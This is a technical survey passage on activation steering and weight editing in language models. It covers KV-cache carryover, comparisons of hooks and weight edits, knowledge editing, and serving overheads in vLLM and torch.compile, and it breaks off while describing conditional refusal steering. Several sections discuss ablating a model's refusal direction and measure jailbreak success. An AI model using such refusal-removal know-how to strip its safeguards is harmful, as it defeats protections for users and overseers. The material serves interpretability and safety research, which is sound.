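Suppose a hook edits the output of layer 10 while a model processes a prompt. Layers 11 onwards compute their keys and values from the edited residual stream, and the software stores them in the KV cache. If someone removes the hook after 50 tokens of the reply, the next token passes through an unmodified network, but attention still uses the stored keys and values from the edited run. Undoing the edit requires recomputing the cache from the text, and even then the 50 tokens written under the edit remain in the context.

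Restoring the original weights in the middle of a reply also leaves edited keys and values in the cache. A complete weight edit changes the embedding too, so it can affect stored keys and values from the first layer on. If someone adds a hook after the model has processed the prompt, the cache still holds unedited keys and values for every prompt token.

An edit can carry forward through both the cache and the generated text, and their effects are hard to separate in an ordinary conversation. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated them by fixing the text of the first exchange. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards a concept, such as love or programming, while it processed that exchange, then removed the steering and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The steered and unsteered runs could differ only in their cached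 keys and values. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such an injection, the average probability of "yes" was 0.8% without steering and 39.9% with it. Without the document, steering raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the model's answers about injection. Steering hardly affected its answers to factual questions that it normally got right, but shifted its answers to some confusing questions by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect on answers about injection may come from greater uncertainty. When asked which of nine concepts had been injected, the model in the best prompting condition identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, though it never identified cats or bread. These results are better evidence because the cache must have kept information about the particular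 concept for the model to identify it.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the cache directly, changing the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt. Later tokens then draw on the altered cache, and no hook changes their own activations. The paper argues that this avoids the amplification that can occur when a hook edits every new token, since each edit adds to changes passed on by earlier tokens.

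The attention average makes it easier to see how much one edited token can do. Suppose an existing token has an attention weight of 2, before the weights are scaled to sum to one, and a value of 1. Adding a prompt token with weight 1 and value 4 would bring the total weight to 3 and the total contribution to 2·1 + 1·4 = 6. Editing the existing token to have weight 3 and value 2 instead would give the same totals.

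Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that such an edit exists if some direction changes the token's key, and thus its score with the current query, without changing its value. The edit can then adjust the key and value separately. The match is exact for one query and a family of others. Outside that family, the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from it. The proof covers one attention head and holds the other activations fixed, so it does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

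Zhu and Zhu then tested short edits, starting at the final prompt token, on four models and five tasks. Editing even one token often produced much of the effect of steering the whole reply, and harmed general capabilities less. Some edits still affected the format of a final answer after a long chain of thought.

### Editing all tokens or only the reply

A hook that acts only on generated tokens leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, so it can't affect the first word of the reply, which the model predicts while processing the last prompt token. This matters because refusals often begin with the first word. A permanent weight edit always applies to both the prompt and the generated tokens.

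Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared editing the prompt tokens with editing the response tokens for sycophancy. On 300 questions, they measured how much each edit closed the gap between the model's behaviour under sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. Editing the prompt tokens closed 54.5% of the gap, editing the response tokens closed 21.0%, and editing both closed 74.9%. The two effects were almost additive, which suggests that neither edit made the other redundant. But Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that the edits also differed in direction, layer and method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

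### Changing an answer or changing a state

Suppose a model keeps a running total of 5 and the next instruction is to add 3. If an edit makes it answer 10 instead of 8, the edit may have changed the stored total to 7, or it may have pushed the output directly towards 10. Changing the instruction to "add 4" shows which happened, because the model will answer 11 if the stored total is 7 and 10 if the edit acts on the output.

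Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built an experiment on this principle. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Each of the eight states combines one of four visible values with a hidden bit. The visible value depends only on which moves have occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. The experiment used two sets of rules, Q₈ and D₈, named after the mathematical groups that define them.

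Shih and colleagues edited the activation at the token for the current hidden bit by adding the average difference between activations for the bit's two values. They confined the edit to a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register, and left the printed token unchanged. In cases where the original and edited states should lead to different next bits, the model's prediction agreed with the edited state 80% of the time in Q₈ and 91% in D₈, compared with about 2% for control edits in random or perpendicular subspaces. Training the model to write the intermediate states had made the register usable, whereas the original Qwen model and a version fine-tuned only on final states stayed at chance.

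When the researchers kept the edited state but changed the next move, the prediction changed accordingly. The bit that followed from the actual move was ahead of the alternative by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. In another control, they inserted an activation from a real sequence whose next bit conflicted with the current move. The model followed the current move in 80% of Q₈ cases and 90% of D₈ cases, so it was not copying the source sequence's next bit. A Mistral model trained the same way reached 93% and 94% agreement in the main test.

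These tests supplied the correct states up to the edit. Another test had the model write its own states and kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit, 77% of the D₈ runs and 46% of the Q₈ runs. Agreement was still 90% in D₈ but fell to 66% in Q₈, below the 70% threshold set in advance. The final answer followed the edited state in 85% of cases in D₈ and 72% in Q₈.

Quite different edits can produce similar answers. Shih and colleagues also steered the Q₈ model with a function vector, which is built from the average outputs of selected attention heads during a task. This steering produced the target next state on 64% of held-out examples. But the change it made was 2.19 times as large as the register edit, the cosine between the two was only 0.25, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the register's subspace. The steering therefore did not write to the register directly,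 though later layers might have converted it into a register edit.

Shih and colleagues distinguish behavioural equivalence, where two interventions produce the same answer, from mechanistic equivalence, where they produce it through the same computation. The proof that a complete hook and the matching weight edit pass the same vectors between layers shows that they are equivalent in both senses, which equal refusal rates alone could not show.

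### Natural activations and much larger steering vectors

Shih and colleagues next tested steering on two tasks, changing present-tense verbs to the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten examples. The "correct" prompts paired each input with its right answer, and the "shuffled" prompts paired the same answers with the wrong inputs. The researchers tried to steer each model to perform the task when given a shuffled prompt.

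If steering works by recreating the activation the model normally has during the task, copying in that activation from the correct prompt should work too. The table shows how far each intervention at the last prompt token shifted the model towards the right answer, as a percentage of the shift from copying in the natural activation at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
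|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Another task's vector, same length as the function vector | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same length as the function vector | 18% | −32% |

At the strengths where they worked, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled down to the size of a natural change, they had almost no effect. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had an effect, but in Qwen a vector for a different task had a slightly larger effect than the right one, so a vector's effect isn't always specific to the task it came from.

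The reference is bound to be strong because it includes the last layer, whose output determines the scores for the next token. The one-layer transplant may have failed because all the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt, and later layers continued to use information from them. The task might be represented at those tokens or spread over several layers. Shih and colleagues claim only that successful steering need not recreate the natural activation at the tested point. They chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there.

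They also tested whether the network quickly turned the added vector into a lasting representation of the task. If it did, the effect should remain when the vector is subtracted a few layers later. In all 14 cases where steering had a clear effect, subtracting the vector eliminated that effect until late in the network, at block 22 or later in Qwen and 18 or later in Llama. At that depth, control vectors of the same size also affected the answers.

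In a final test, the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the labels were then swapped. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93.3% of cases and Llama in 70.3%. But the effect of steering did not switch labels when the assignment changed, so the vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

### How far this applies to refusal

The finding about size does not transfer directly to ablation. A researcher can choose the length of a steering vector, but ablation removes only what an activation already has along r̂. In the toy example, ablation moves the harmful average by 6.4, which is 1.28 times the natural gap of 5 between harmful and harmless requests. The ratio would be larger if both averages had large components along r̂ and differed little. Even a modest change can produce an unnatural activation, which is why Marshall and colleagues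 object to setting the component along r̂ to zero.

The one-layer transplant is also a poor comparison for full ablation, which covers every token and layer. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu provide more direct evidence on refusal. They disabled the 3,000 connections that ranked highest for producing the refusal component at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.94 to −9.73. They then restored only the component along the refusal direction at that layer to its normal value for each prompt token. The log-odds rose to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the loss. A change of natural size at one layer was therefore almost enough to restore refusal, although it covered all the prompt tokens and not just the last. For sycophancy, by contrast, replacing the component along its response direction explained less than a third of the natural change in behaviour.

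Whether r̂ represents a state as the register does is a separate question. Refusal has no known rule for computing the next state, so researchers cannot change the next move and check the result. The nearest equivalent is to ask the model different questions about the same request, as Zhao and colleagues did to separate harmfulness from refusal. Their results suggest that the refusal direction can control whether a model declines a request without changing its assessment of the harm.

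## Direct comparisons of steering and weight editing

Several studies from 2026 score steering and weight edits on the same tasks, such as truthful answers, mathematics, refusal under attack and updated facts. One method may score higher because it uses a better direction, a stronger change or a better location. A comparison isolates the effect of using a hook instead of a weight edit only if all three match. But if they match, and the change is affine and acts on a linear layer's output, the two methods are mathematically guaranteed to give equal results. The experiments therefore mostly compare edits that compute different functions.

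### The term that only a weight change has

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare a small change to an MLP's input with a small change to its weights. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated MLP:

```
GLU(h) = W_d m,   where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)
```

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. W_d is the writer matrix. If a hook adds Δh to the input, or training changes the three matrices, the output changes by approximately

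```
steering:  W_d [(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]
weights:   W_d [(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]  +  ΔW_d m
```

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Both lines ignore products of two small changes. The brackets have the same form, so steering can imitate changes to W_g and W_u. Take a toy MLP with single numbers, where φ leaves positive numbers alone, h = 2, W_g = 1, W_u = 3 and W_d = 0.5. The output is 0.5 · 2 · 6 = 6. Adding 0.1 to h raises it to 6.615, and so does changing W_g to 1.05 and W_u to 3.15. (The approximation gives 6.6.)

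Only the weight change has the last term, ΔW_d m, which can change parts of the output that steering the input cannot. For example, if one row of W_d is zero, the matching output coordinate stays zero whatever the hook does to h, but a change to W_d can make it nonzero. A hook on the MLP's output can supply the missing term, so Adila and colleagues prefer to steer there rather than at the input.

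In an MLP block, weight orthogonalization consists entirely of this last term, with ΔW_d = −r̂r̂ᵀW_d. The formula is exact here because the output is linear in W_d.

### Changing the skip path and the MLP together

To compare a weight edit with a hook after the whole block, Adila and colleagues simplify the block to x + W₂F(x), where F(x) stands for the neuron activations, and apply both kinds of edit at once:

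```
(I + A)(x + (W₂ + ΔW)F(x))
```

The matrix A represents the steering, and directional ablation sets A = −r̂r̂ᵀ. Steering alone must multiply x and the MLP's output by the same matrix, while a weight edit alone can change only the MLP's output.

In their example, x is a single number and F(x) = ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The stream has two coordinates, and the original block produces (x + F(x), 0). The two edits can reach these outputs:

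```
weight edit:  (x + α₁F(x),  α₂F(x))
steering:     (β₁(x + F(x)),  β₂(x + F(x)))
```

Three possible goals show what each can do.

| Goal | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = −1 | Weight edit | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the first coordinate | 4 | −2 | Impossible | β₁ = 2 |
| Put ReLU(x) in the second coordinate | 1 | 0 | α₂ = 1 | Impossible |
| Put \|x\| in the first coordinate | 1 | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

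At x = −1 the neuron outputs 0, so the weight edit leaves the first coordinate at −1 for every α₁ and cannot meet the first or third goal. Steering cannot meet the second goal, because a value of 0 at x = −1 requires β₂ = 0, which also gives 0 at x = 1. Steering cannot produce |x| either, because it would need β₁ = −1 at x = −1 and β₁ = ½ at x = 1. The two edits together can produce |x|. The weight edit changes the MLP's contribution from F(x) to −2F(x), and steering multiplies the sum by −1, which gives −x + 2F(x) = |x|.

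These limits are less strict in a real network. The weight edit fails here because the block has only one neuron. With a second neuron computing ReLU(−x), the edited block could output x, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Steering can also separate x from F(x) if they lie along different directions, though Adila and colleagues note that this may require a matrix with very large entries.

### Trained steering and full fine-tuning

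Adila and colleagues then trained both steering and weight changes on six benchmarks of common sense, mathematics and nested list operations, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their steering added a low-rank linear function of the activation after every block. It trained about 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Its average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning's.

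The differences on individual tasks are larger than those in the averages, where they partly cancel. On Llama-3.2-1B, steering scored 2.0 points lower on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and 1.9 points higher on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. Qwen 3 4B lost 3.1 points on the list task.

A constant vector at each layer, which is closer to activation addition, averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. A rank-one matrix, which adds one vector in an amount that depends on the activation, averaged 0.9 to 2.8 points below full fine-tuning and beat the constant vector on three of the four models. Letting the change depend on the activation therefore usually helped somewhat, although the matrix also had slightly more parameters.

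Training steering and weight edits together did not help at first, even though the two can express different functions, because both learned much the same change. Adila and colleagues then forced the two to write along perpendicular directions. They compared this combination with full fine-tuning, steering alone and LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. The combination had the best accuracy outright in three of nine pairings of model and task, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. In another pairing, LoRA alone reached 64.3% and the combination 59.3%. The difference in expressive power is algebraically certain, but it mattered little on these tasks.

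Gradient descent chose each change separately, so the changes differed in direction and strength. They also differed in location, because full fine-tuning altered the attention blocks too. The result is evidence that a small trained intervention can match fine-tuning's accuracy, but whether it does so through the same computation remains open. Adila and colleagues warn that their first-order analysis may fail for large changes. They changed the location and the number of steered layers together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They did not study latency, memory use or side effects in any depth.

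### Turning a steering vector into selected weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a steering vector and use it to decide which weights to edit. They compute a mean difference v for the output of each attention and MLP block. Each attention head and each MLP neuron then counts as a separate component with its own output weights W, and receives the edit

```
ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ,   where k̂ = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖
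```

For an input h, this edit adds λ(k̂ᵀh) times the unit vector v̂ to the component's output. The added term is therefore large when the component already writes strongly along v, and small otherwise.

The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. If g is within a threshold of zero, λ is exactly zero and the component is unchanged. Beyond the threshold, λ grows in proportion to the excess. For example, with a threshold of 0.3, a component with g = 0.5 gets twice the edit of one with g = 0.4, and one with g = 0.1 gets none. A negative g beyond the threshold gives a negative λ, which weakens a component that works against the desired behaviour.

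Weight orthogonalization has the same form as Steer2Edit's weight edit. If v̂ = r̂, then −r̂r̂ᵀW equals −‖Wᵀr̂‖ r̂k̂ᵀ, so the two edits differ only in strength. Orthogonalization gives every component exactly the strength that cancels its output along r̂, whereas Steer2Edit can leave many components unchanged.

Sun and colleagues used the method to make models refuse more often under jailbreak attacks, prefer true answers to false ones, and reason more briefly. They compared it with three kinds of steering. Representation engineering adds a vector to every block's output. Contrastive activation addition adds one direction at a single layer. ODESteer changes the activation at that same layer in several small steps, using a learned function of the activation. Each method can increase the target behaviour while weakening other abilities, so the table compares them at equal accuracy on unrelated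 or general tasks.

| Goal | Models | Average gain over the best steering method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal under attack | Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B | 17.2% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3 8B | 9.8% |
| Shorter reasoning | Qwen3 4B, OpenMath-Nemotron 7B | 12.2% |

Where the methods intervene probably explains part of this. The methods that steer at one layer hardly shortened the models' reasoning, and the successful weight edits for that task were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. For refusal, the edits were concentrated in a few attention heads, and contrastive activation addition came close to Steer2Edit on Mistral.

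According to Sun and colleagues, steering and editing used the same vectors. That is consistent with representation engineering, but the two single-layer methods steer the residual stream along their own directions. Even representation engineering shifts a block's output by the same amount for every input, while the effect of the edits varies with the input and many components are left unedited. Steer2Edit also had three settings to tune on held-out data, while representation engineering had one.

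A hook could make exactly the same change as Steer2Edit by adding λv̂(k̂ᵀh) for each component. The gain must therefore come from the choice of components and strengths, not from storing the edit in the weights. Sun and colleagues' ablations support this. When they kept the weight edits but replaced the input direction, the score g or the rule for λ with simpler versions, the overall balance between the target behaviour and other abilities got worse.

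### Turning a weight edit into steering vectors

*First-Order Steering* does the reverse and derives a steering vector from a weight change. It trains a LoRA weight change for a behaviour and multiplies it by a strength s, so that s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 gives the fully adapted one. The steering vector is the rate at which a layer's activation changes with s at s = 0, averaged over many prompts.

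The translation loses information in two ways. Suppose an activation x passes through two weights, and the adapted model multiplies each weight by 1 + s, so the result is (1 + s)²x. The rate of change at s = 0 is 2x, which leaves out the effect of the s²x term. For inputs 1 and 3, the rates are 2 and 6, and averaging them to 4 removes the dependence on the input.

| Input | Adapted model, s = 1 | Straight-line estimate, x + 2x | Constant vector, x + 4 |
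|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 7 |

The linear approximation leaves out the curvature in s, and the constant also leaves out the difference between the inputs. *First-Order Steering* proves a bound on both errors that depends on the size of the second derivatives, and adds correction terms to the merged weight changes to keep those derivatives small.

Three models were trained to answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language, and every combination of the three styles was tested. Classifiers judged whether each reply followed the requested style. When all methods steered at the same layer, the translated vectors succeeded 46.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the best of five other steering methods. Most of that lead came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and on Gemma the lead was only 0.7 points. The methods shared a layer, but each found its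 own direction and used its own recommended settings.

A closer match comes from comparing the merged weight changes with vectors derived from the same changes at all layers:

| Model | Merged weights | Vectors at all layers | Vectors at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 35.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% |

Here both methods use the same layers and the same values of s, and the steering direction comes from the weight change. They differ only in that the effect of the weight change depends on the input, while the vectors are fixed. Using vectors instead of the weight change lowered performance by 11 points in Qwen and by 34 or more in the other models, though the results do not show how much of the loss came from the straight-line estimate and how much from averaging. Steering at more layers did not always help.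 Mistral used analogies as requested 76.0% of the time with merged weights, 16.6% with a vector at one layer and 0.3% with vectors at every layer.

### Keeping the dependence on the input

A constant vector may be a poor substitute, but a weight edit can respond to its input without starting from training. Zhu and Khalili fit a quadratic score, f(x) = xᵀWx + wᵀx + b, that separates activations with and without a behaviour, and steer along its gradient, 2Wx + w. A linear layer can absorb this edit.

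In one dimension, the score f(x) = 2x − x²/2 has the gradient 2 − x. At full strength, steering along this gradient moves an activation of 0 up by 2 and an activation of 3 down by 1, so both end at 2. Adding the average shift, 0.5, to both activations would leave them 3 apart, as before.

Zhu and Khalili ran this comparison on Llama-2 7B. They trained one quadratic score on the output of a single attention head, then steered with either the score's gradient for each input or that gradient's average over the training data. They tuned the strength of each version. The table shows the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so evasive answers add little to the result.

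| Steering | Changes with the input? | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | Yes | 20.4% |
| Quadratic score, averaged | No | 13.5% |
| Linear probe | No | 13.3% |
| Mean difference | No | 18.8% |

The first two rows share a location and an average direction, so comparing them is an unusually clean test of whether responding to the input helps. Responding to the input clearly improved this score. But the plain mean difference, which is the same for every input, came within 1.6 points of the quadratic version and disturbed ordinary text less, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.17 compared with 2.41.

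The results for strengthening refusal on the same model were also close. One type of attack succeeded 4.0% of the time with quadratic steering and 7.8% with the mean difference. The rates were 9% and 10% for a second type, and 1% with both methods for a third. Quadratic steering had a larger advantage in reducing sycophancy, with nearly twice the effect of contrastive activation addition.

None of these scores shows how a hook differs from a weight edit, because each change would score the same, apart from rounding effects, if it were stored in the model's parameters.

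### Replacing a fact

Knowledge editing gives a model a new answer to a factual question while leaving other facts unchanged. Two established methods, ROME and MEMIT, do this by editing MLP weights. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compares these methods with a steering method called MEGA. MEGA learns a map from activations on prompts with the old fact to activations on prompts with the new one, then applies it with forward hooks over a range of middle and late layers. A separate detector turns the hooks on only when a prompt concerns the edited fact.

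They tested 120 edits from CounterFact, a standard benchmark. On Llama-2 7B, the success rates were:

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, original wording | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| New fact, paraphrased | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Unrelated facts unchanged | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| New fact despite doubt, test I | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| New fact despite doubt, test II | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

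MEGA averaged 0.95 over all five tests, compared with 0.69 for MEMIT and 0.63 for ROME. Nearly all of the lead comes from the last two rows, where the prompt casts doubt on the new fact. The averages over the first three rows are 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, which are too close to tell apart with 120 edits.

Another benchmark, Popular, tests whether an edit carries over to facts that follow from it. If an edit changes someone's employer, the model should also change its answer about where that person's employer is based. On GPT2-XL, steering with MEGA averaged 0.50, compared with 0.40 for ROME. On Llama-2 7B, MEGA averaged 0.42, behind MEMIT at 0.48 and ROME at 0.50. MEGA also produced the new fact itself less often there, in 82% of cases compared with 99% for ROME.

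The methods in these tests differed in the direction, strength and location of their changes. ROME edits one layer and MEMIT five, while MEGA's hooks covered between 17 and 26 layers, and each method calculates its change differently. MEGA also uses a detector to decide when to apply its hooks, whereas ROME's and MEMIT's edits are active for every prompt. The detector may help explain the results under doubt, because once it recognises the subject, the hooks push towards the new fact whatever else the prompt contains. Cao and colleagues tested only single edits on two older models. Using the same detector to switch between the original weights and ROME's edited ones would show how much of MEGA's advantage comes from the detector.

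## Measurements of speed and operation in serving systems

A hook and a weight edit can give the same outputs but run at different speeds. Editing the weights doesn't change the size of the matrices, so the edited model does exactly as much arithmetic as the original. A hook adds work to every forward pass, although the projection itself is a tiny part of that work.

### Counting the arithmetic

For a stream of width d, the dot product r̂ᵀx takes d multiplications and about d additions. Multiplying r̂ by the result and subtracting that from x takes another d multiplications and d subtractions. One projection therefore takes about 4d operations per token, while multiplying the same vector by a d × d matrix requires about 2d².

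Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Projecting the refusal direction out of one activation vector takes 16,384 operations, while multiplying that vector by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 33.6 million, or 2,048 times as many. Complete ablation needs a projection after the embedding and after each of the 64 additions to the residual stream. These 65 projections take about 1.1 million operations per token. A whole forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight, or 16 billion per token, so ablation adds less than 0.01% to the operation count.

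Measurements confirm that the arithmetic takes little time. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) timed the addition of a steering vector in two small diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. Generating one sample took 25.73 seconds with the vector and 25.66 without it in one model, and 22.15 and 21.49 seconds in the other. The runs with and without the vector probably used the same research code, so comparing them would not reveal any slowdown from using that code instead of a production server.

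### Kernel launches and CUDA graphs

A GPU runs each operation as a kernel, a small program that the CPU has to launch. The toy hook computes a dot product, a multiplication and a subtraction, which normally take three kernels, so 65 projections add 195 launches to each forward pass. Python also needs time to call each hook. If a launch takes 5 microseconds (an assumed but realistic figure) and the GPU has to wait for each one, the launches add about 1 millisecond. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured 7.0 milliseconds per token for Llama-3.1-8B on an unmodified server. The launches would add about 14% to that time.

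(With a model on a GPU, the toy hook would also copy its direction across from the CPU on every call. Moving the direction once, before registering the hook, avoids this.)

Generating text takes many short kernels, and *Foundry* (2026) notes that launching them one by one can take a significant part of the total time. Servers therefore record the sequence of kernels in a forward pass once, as a CUDA graph, and replay the whole sequence with a single launch. In *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026), recording one forward pass of a diffusion model as a graph cut the CPU's time for issuing work from 19.4 to 10.0 milliseconds and left the output scores exactly the same.

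Replaying a graph repeats the recorded operations at the same memory addresses and with the same tensor shapes. According to *CoRun* (2026), servers record graphs for a set of sizes and pad smaller batches to fit, so a batch of 31 tokens can use the graph for 32. They commonly use graphs for generating tokens but not for processing prompts, whose lengths vary too much. The serving engine vLLM records its graphs at start-up unless the user turns them off.

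Python does not run during graph replay, so a hook registered after recording never runs. If a hook is active during recording and uses only GPU operations, the graph includes its kernels and repeats them even after the hook is removed. Recording normally fails if the hook copies a number to the CPU to decide what to do next. A tool that lets users write arbitrary Python hooks therefore usually runs the model in eager mode, without graphs. The CPU must then launch each of the model's own kernels separately, which can take far longer than launching the hook's three.

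### Hooks in compiled models

PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, raises a similar problem. It traces a model's Python code and turns it into faster code. Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, explains that the compiler traces a module's `__call__` method, including any forward hooks, so hooks that exist before compilation and never change should work. In older versions, the compiled program ignored hooks.

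Changing a hook after compilation is less safe. By default, the compiler does not check whether a module's hooks have changed since the trace. With the earlier toy network, this could go wrong as follows:

```python
compiled = torch.compile(net)
with project_out(net.blocks[1], direction):
    during = compiled(x)    # the first call traces the hook
after = compiled(x)         # may still project out the direction
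```

The handle has removed the hook from `net`, but the compiled code may still contain the projection, in which case `after` could not be used as a baseline.

Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards=False` makes the compiler check the hooks with guards, which test the assumptions behind a piece of compiled code. If a guard fails, PyTorch recompiles the code. Jain (2025), in *Inside torch.compile Guards*, explains that PyTorch evaluates the guards on every call, while the GPU waits. In an example with deeply nested modules, all the guards together took about 0.9 milliseconds. That would be 13% of the 7.0 milliseconds per token in the serving test above, though guards on hooks would account for only part of the 0.9 milliseconds.

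Guards can also cause repeated compilation. If the strength of an edit is an ordinary Python number, the compiler may treat it as a constant and compile again whenever it changes. By default, PyTorch stops compiling new versions of the function after eight recompilations and runs it in eager mode when no existing version fits. Jain recommends storing such a number in a tensor, whose value can change without failing a guard.

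Some modules are difficult to trace, so the compiler calls each as a unit. A hook on one of these modules splits the compiled code in two and makes the module run outside it. Constable warns that this can slow a model considerably.

### Steering under load

*ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) measured how much these problems matter on a busy server. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on two A100 GPUs with vLLM 0.11.1 and sent it 250 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, as fast as the server would accept them. They steered the activations at a single layer and measured the average time between output tokens.

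Steering increased the time per token by 154% with NNsight, a Python library for inspecting and changing model internals, by 443% with TransformerLens, and by 1.2% with ORIGAMI, the system that Blum and colleagues built. If the unmodified server took 10 milliseconds per token, steering would raise that to about 25.4 milliseconds with NNsight, 54.3 with TransformerLens and 10.1 with ORIGAMI.

ORIGAMI stays fast because its compiler puts the edit into the model's code before vLLM records the CUDA graphs. Its kernels never wait for the CPU, so the server can replay them with the rest of the model. In tests of nine methods on up to four models, ORIGAMI reduced throughput by an average of 1.84%. Refusal ablation had the largest overhead of the nine because it acts at every layer.

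The percentages for NNsight and TransformerLens include more than the overhead of a PyTorch hook. In the steering and probing tests, both tools reduced throughput by at least 85%. NNsight's 154% rise in time per token would reduce throughput by only 61% if the server handled the same number of requests at once, so NNsight must also have handled fewer at a time or taken longer to process their prompts. Blum and colleagues ran TransformerLens only once. They also did not report results for vLLM with its graphs turned off and no steering, which would have shown how much of the slowdown came from losing the graphs.

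Results for a third tool, EasySteer, are better evidence because it is built on vLLM and can run with or without graphs. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) reported in *EasySteer* that the tool was 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as earlier steering frameworks. In Blum and colleagues' tests, its speed depended on the mode. Simple steering inside the graph added about as little overhead as it did with ORIGAMI. More complex edits split the graph and ran Python between the pieces, which raised the average time between tokens by up to 68%. In eager mode, four methods, including refusal ablation, raised that time by 148–510%, compared with at most 8% for the same methods in ORIGAMI.

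Yu and colleagues measured how much reading activations, without changing them, slows a model. PyTorch hooks at seven places in each layer added 34.0–59.8% to the running time of three models. Much of that may come from copying the activations to the CPU's memory, which an edit does not require. They also found that reading activations can slightly change a model's output. Compilers often fuse neighbouring operations into one kernel, and reading a value between two of them prevents this and adds a rounding step. In 16-bit arithmetic, reading attention's queries and keys changed the output, but reading the residual stream did not.

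### Editing one request in a shared batch

A server usually processes many users' requests together. vLLM puts the tokens from all these requests into a single tensor with one row per token, so a hook that edits the whole tensor affects every user's request.

The plug-in *vLLM-lens*, developed by Alan Cooney, uses vLLM's own records to find the right rows. Suppose request A has four prompt tokens, request B is generating one token and request C has three prompt tokens:

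```
row               0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
request           A  A  A  A  B  C  C  C
query_start_loc = [0, 4, 5, 8]
```

The list `query_start_loc` gives the row where each request begins, followed by the total number of rows. A second list, `req_ids`, gives the requests in order. To edit only request C, the hook changes rows 5 to 7. It has to look up the rows again for every forward pass because requests join and leave the batch. If tensor parallelism splits each layer's computation across GPUs, every GPU has to apply the edit. Adding other kinds of hook requires changing the plug-in's source code.

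ORIGAMI keeps a table on the GPU with one bit for each combination of request and edit. Before each pass, the server updates the bits, and the kernels read them to select which rows to change. The table stays at the same address, so the recorded graph remains valid. To turn an edit off for everyone, the server disables its kernels within the graph, which takes microseconds. In one test, turning off six methods one after another raised throughput from 6,815 to 7,435 tokens per second, and the server then ran as fast as unmodified vLLM.

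*vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) describes the first version of IBM's vLLM Hook, which attached PyTorch forward hooks after vLLM had loaded the model. Yu and colleagues tested an early version for reading activations and found that it took 5 to 8 times as long per output token as unmodified vLLM, even with one request arriving per second. Each hook paused the model to copy data to the CPU, which also prevented CUDA graph replay. Version 1 instead builds both reading and steering into the CUDA graphs by default and uses forward hooks only in eager mode. Users can override the steering settings for each request.

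Per-request edits conflict with another common optimization, prefix caching. If two prompts begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, a server can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them. But a request without an edit should not reuse keys and values that the server computed with an edit applied. ORIGAMI does not yet support different edits for requests that share a cached prefix.

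### Refusing only when a condition is met

Choosing an edit for each request still requires someone to make the choice. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, let the model's activations decide. Their method, CAST, makes models refuse more often, but only for chosen kinds of prompt. It uses a condition vector c, which represents a category such as hate speech, and a behaviour vector v, which promotes refusal:

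```
s  = cosine similarity of h and its projection onto c
h' = h + αv    if s > θ
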